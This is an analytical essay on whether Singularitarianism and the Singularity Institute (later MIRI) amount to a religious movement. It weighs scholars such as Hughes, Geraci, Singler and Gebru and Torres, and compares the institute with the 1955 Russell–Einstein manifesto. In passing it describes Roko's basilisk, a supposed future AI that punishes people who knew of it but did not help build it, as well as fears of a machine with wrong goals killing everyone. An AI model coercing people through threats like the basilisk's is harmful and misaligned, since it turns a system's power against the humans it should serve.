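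Amarnath Amarasingam used a narrower version of this approach in 2008. He argued that futurology, meaning Kurzweil and similar writers, was a new religious movement, the term scholars prefer to "cult". According to Tirosh-Samuelson, he based this on its "charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, mystique, and a fairly complete vision of salvation". He also said that such movements usually meet the needs of individual members, claim some lost or newly discovered knowledge, offer a direct and transforming experience, have little organised concern with the wider society, and depend on a leader whose death or disgrace may end them.

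At least some readers found Yudkowsky charismatic, and his essays were certainly authoritative. But the institute had a board and filed tax returns, so it was not loosely organised, and it wanted to protect the whole world, so it was not indifferent to society. It also survived the failure of its leader's main plans and kept its donors.

Amarasingam used an unusual method. He assumed that the futurologists' predictions would come true, and asked whether futurology could then compete with older religions for members if people chose whichever offered them the most. This was sensible if he only wanted to measure the threat to the churches. But if Kurzweil's medicine kept people alive for centuries, they would probably regard it as medicine, so the argument that futurology is a religion seems stronger if its promises fail.

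Hughes gave the longest account of where the movement's ideas came from. In 1626 Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis* described a religiously tolerant island whose scientists worked to cure disease and restore youth. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet and William Godwin hoped that reason would conquer death as well as oppression. Hughes accepted the view of several historians that the idea of progress was a secular version of the Christian hope for God's kingdom. A later book excerpt by Geraci, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, makes the same claim about the salvation people expect from technology.

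Some of the links are well documented. Julian Huxley, the biologist who named transhumanism, had earlier published *Religion without Revelation*. He also wrote the introduction to the English edition of the main work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who thought that human minds were converging on a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. Other links are only resemblances. Tirosh-Samuelson compared Kurzweil with Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian who wanted science to raise the dead, but she acknowledged that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology.

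The idea of the Singularity also had secular precursors. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams worked out a law of acceleration in 1904 from the growth of coal production. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

The Singularity is religious by descent in the same sense as socialism, which also had Christian ancestors and promised a better world. Huxley's friends J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, whom today's transhumanists admire, belonged to the Communist Party. If we call every movement that descends from Christian hope a religion, we have to include much of modern politics. We also can't judge the Singularity's claims by their religious origins, just as we can't judge a chemist's results by chemistry's partial origin in alchemy.

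### A transhumanist's view of the institute

Hughes is the most useful of these scholars on the institute because he knew the people involved well, but he is also the least neutral. He is a sociologist, but he wrote as a transhumanist and had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom in 2005. He belonged to the movement's left wing, which wanted governments to regulate new technologies and make them available to everyone. By his own account, libertarians and Singularitarians had recently, in 2009, taken control of the World Transhumanist Association's board and pushed the left out.

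He called the institute the "messianic" kind of Singularitarianism. He wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were making a semi-monastic effort to build a machine that would protect humanity from other machines, which he considered "a form of magical thinking". He had first made the argument in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which also included Yudkowsky's views on AI.

The comparison with a messiah is fair in one respect, because in its early years the institute hoped that a small group would create a single being powerful enough to save everyone. "Magical" is harder to justify, even though the plan may have been hopeless, as Karnofsky gave good reasons to think. A plan is magical if its parts have no causal connection with the result, as when someone sticks pins in a doll. The institute's plan had such a connection, since the goals that programmers give a powerful machine would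 affect what it did.

Hughes also wrote that most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky few who would merge with superintelligence while everyone else stayed behind. He quoted Moravec and cited no survey. The claim fits some of Moravec's writing but contradicts Yudkowsky's *Principles*, which excluded anyone who wanted to leave the rest of humanity behind.

He also wrote that most Singularitarians thought technology would reach the Singularity whatever people did, just as most believers in the millennium think God's plan will go ahead regardless. But the institute thought that a few programmers could determine whether it brought catastrophe or paradise. His account therefore makes the institute an exception to the pattern he considered most typical of religious prophecy.

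Hughes expected trouble, mainly violence against transhumanists, because so many people thought the fate of humanity was at stake. In 2011 anarchist groups that claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists had named the Singularity Institute, Thiel and de Grey among dozens of targets. He was also puzzled that so few people who feared AI had done more than give "a couple of dollars" to research. He guessed that they had not grown up with guns and lived too far apart to plot. A simpler explanation, which the Less Wrong surveys support, is that most of them were not very sure of their views and so were unlikely to turn to violence.

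### A test with a control

Geraci's test lacks a control, but a 1955 manifesto can serve as one. In it, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to a long campaign by scientists against nuclear war. If it passes Geraci's test, the test is flawed, because Russell was famous for rejecting religion.

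| | Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | The institute's Friendly AI writings | The Russell–Einstein manifesto (1955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division between mind and body | Yes. A person is a pattern that can move to a better body | No. The division that matters is between safe and unsafe goals | No. It also asks readers to set aside the division between East and West |
| Alienation | Yes. Biological minds are slow and they die | Partly. Yudkowsky hates death, but the argument does not depend on it | No. People are in danger, but ordinary life is worth saving |
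| Transcendent new world | Yes. The whole universe becomes intelligent | Possible, if the builders succeed | In words only. It offers "a new Paradise" of peace |
| Purified bodies | Yes. People will have virtual bodies or bodies made by tiny robots | Optional. The argument works without them | No |
| What happens if people carry on as usual | The Singularity comes, and is probably good | A machine with the wrong goals probably kills everyone | Sooner or later there may be a nuclear war |
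| Who decides the outcome | Mostly the long-term trend of evolution and technology | The people who build the machine | Governments and the public |

The first four rows are Geraci's criteria. Kurzweil's book meets all of them, as expected, since Geraci developed his account partly from Kurzweil's work. The manifesto meets them only in its language. It ends by offering readers a choice between paradise and "universal death", but religious language alone does not make Russell a prophet. The institute's writings fall between the two. The institute's writers hoped for a transformed world and long lives, but a person could accept their whole argument about Friendly AI while wanting neither.

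The last two rows separate the cases more sharply. Readers of Revelation know from the beginning that God will win. Geraci described this certainty in the ancient texts but left it out of his numbered criteria. Kurzweil comes close to it. He warned about dangers, but he also derived the Singularity from a law he traced back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the Singularity our "destiny". The institute told its supporters that disaster was likely and that nobody had yet worked out how to prevent it. In this respect it is much nearer to Russell and Einstein than to Kurzweil or Saint John.

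It differs from the manifesto, though. Hydrogen bombs existed in 1955 and people had seen them explode, while superintelligent machines were still a forecast in 2005. The manifesto also promised peace, which is much less than an end to ageing, and asked the public, rather than a team of geniuses, to act. These differences are a reason to ask the institute for more evidence than Russell needed.

Broader definitions hide the contrast altogether. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2017), an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, defines technological millenarianism as the belief that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of humanity. This definition covers Kurzweil and the institute, but also anyone who feared that the hydrogen bomb would destroy humanity. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on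 Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, distinguish two senses of "apocalypse". Strictly, it means a text that reveals divine secrets, and in ordinary speech it means the end of the world from any cause, including nuclear war. None of the three cases is an apocalypse in the strict sense, but the institute and the manifesto both said that one in the ordinary sense was possible.

### Singler on anxiety and the basilisk

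The symposium grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, held in the grounds of a house that had belonged to the Panacea Society. Members of this small religious group believed the town was the site of the Garden of Eden and were waiting for Christ. The last member died in 2012, and the society's money paid for a centre to study such movements.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion and AI, gave one of the two main lectures. As Geraci and Robinson summarise her essay, she argued that anxiety lies behind both the hope that AI will save us and the fear that it will destroy us. This helps explain how Kurzweil's optimism and Yudkowsky's alarm could attract people from the same small circle, and sometimes the same person at different ages, as with Yudkowsky. But anxiety is a weak sign of religion, because people are also anxious about real dangers, as the signers of the 1955 manifesto were.

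In 2018 Singler had also written about Roko's basilisk as a case of implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that work in some ways like faith. She compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because you risk little if you are wrong and gain eternal happiness if you are right. The basilisk replaces God with a future AI and the reward with a punishment. Unlike Pascal's God, who judges everybody, the basilisk can threaten only people who have heard of it.

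This is the best example anyone has found of religious reasoning on Less Wrong, and it came from a member rather than a bestseller. But it is a single, unusual post, so it shows something about the community but not what most members believed.

In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali argued that Geraci had asked too narrow a question and neglected race and colonialism. He also argued that Western fears for the survival of humanity may partly be fears of losing white dominance. This claim about motives needs the same kind of evidence as Horgan's claim about death. It also raises the question of whose future people mean when they talk about saving humanity, which can't be answered by listing parallels with Revelation.

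### The argument from shared ancestry

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres took up that question in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the transhumanist movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope to spread intelligence through space, and longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a very important moral duty.

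In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) accepts their argument and summarises it as follows. The seven ideologies descend from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century and share its idea that intelligence can be measured and ought to be increased. As in Christianity, the promise of utopia comes with the threat of apocalypse, because a technology that could remake the universe could also destroy us. Believers respond to this threat by wanting to build the technology first instead of stopping.

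Parts of this are right. Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959, and Tirosh-Samuelson had already written that the project of enhancing people has much in common with eugenics. The same people appear in several of the seven groups. Yudkowsky was an Extropian, then a Singularitarian, and then founded Less Wrong. The institute originally planned to build a superhuman AI before anyone less careful did.

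Hughes has been one of the main critics. In 2023, when the acronym was already circulating, he and Eli Sennesh called the argument a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies whose claims contradict one another. As a transhumanist he had a stake in this, but he was right about the contradictions. The argument would group Thiel with Yudkowsky, despite their open quarrel. The claim that the threat only makes believers hurry also does not fit MIRI, which now wants a halt.

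Hughes had also argued in 2012 that nearly all modern transhumanists reject any state control over who has children, the worst feature of the old eugenics. Gebru and Torres could reply that parents who choose their children's genes may together produce much the same result. That is a serious argument about enhancing humans, but it has little bearing on how to give a machine safe goals.

An idea's origins are a poor guide to whether it is true or harmful. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. A critic who wants to show that a eugenic past still matters has to find its effects in what people do now.

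Silva tried to do this by having a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, only 8 mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, and none made it a main subject. But Silva told the model to put research on discrimination under "AI ethics" and research on misuse and catastrophe under "AI safety", and to give each paper only one label, so the low count among safety papers is partly a result of the method. Few papers in the rest of the field focused on race either. There were only 254 in the whole collection, or about 0.4 per cent. The study supports the complaint that AI researchers neglect racial harm, but it doesn't show that eugenics is the reason.

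### Prophecy without the name

Fisher and Severini looked for earlier influences that are easier to trace. Their 2025 history divides people who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, including Vinge and Kurzweil, who think the transformation is inevitable, and a weak camp, including Bostrom, who think it is only probable.

Fisher and Severini argue that even the weak camp depends on the older prophecy. In his influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. But many of those experts had probably already absorbed Singularitarian ideas, so on this view the surveys made the old belief look more scientific. Fisher and Severini also find the strong version among company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written of "Moore's Law for everything", and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, treats technology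 almost as a force with a will of its own.

This is a fair criticism of Müller and Bostrom's poll, which relied heavily on conference-goers. It applies less well to the later AI Impacts surveys. If researchers had only been repeating a belief from the 1990s, their predicted dates should have stayed about the same, but they moved much closer as the machines improved.

Sceptics often put faith in curves too, though nobody accuses Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, of founding a religion. Modis believes that all growth levels off into an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the Internet and expected it to stop at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has passed 90 per cent. Modis had said that his forecast was only illustrative, but his mistake suggests that people on both sides find it hard not to trust a smooth curve.

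Fisher and Severini's most useful point is that believing powerful AI is certain to arrive makes its arrival more likely. Executives who believe this will conclude that refusing to build it achieves nothing, and will race to build it first. MIRI's campaign for a worldwide halt, by contrast, makes sense only if people can still decide not to build it.
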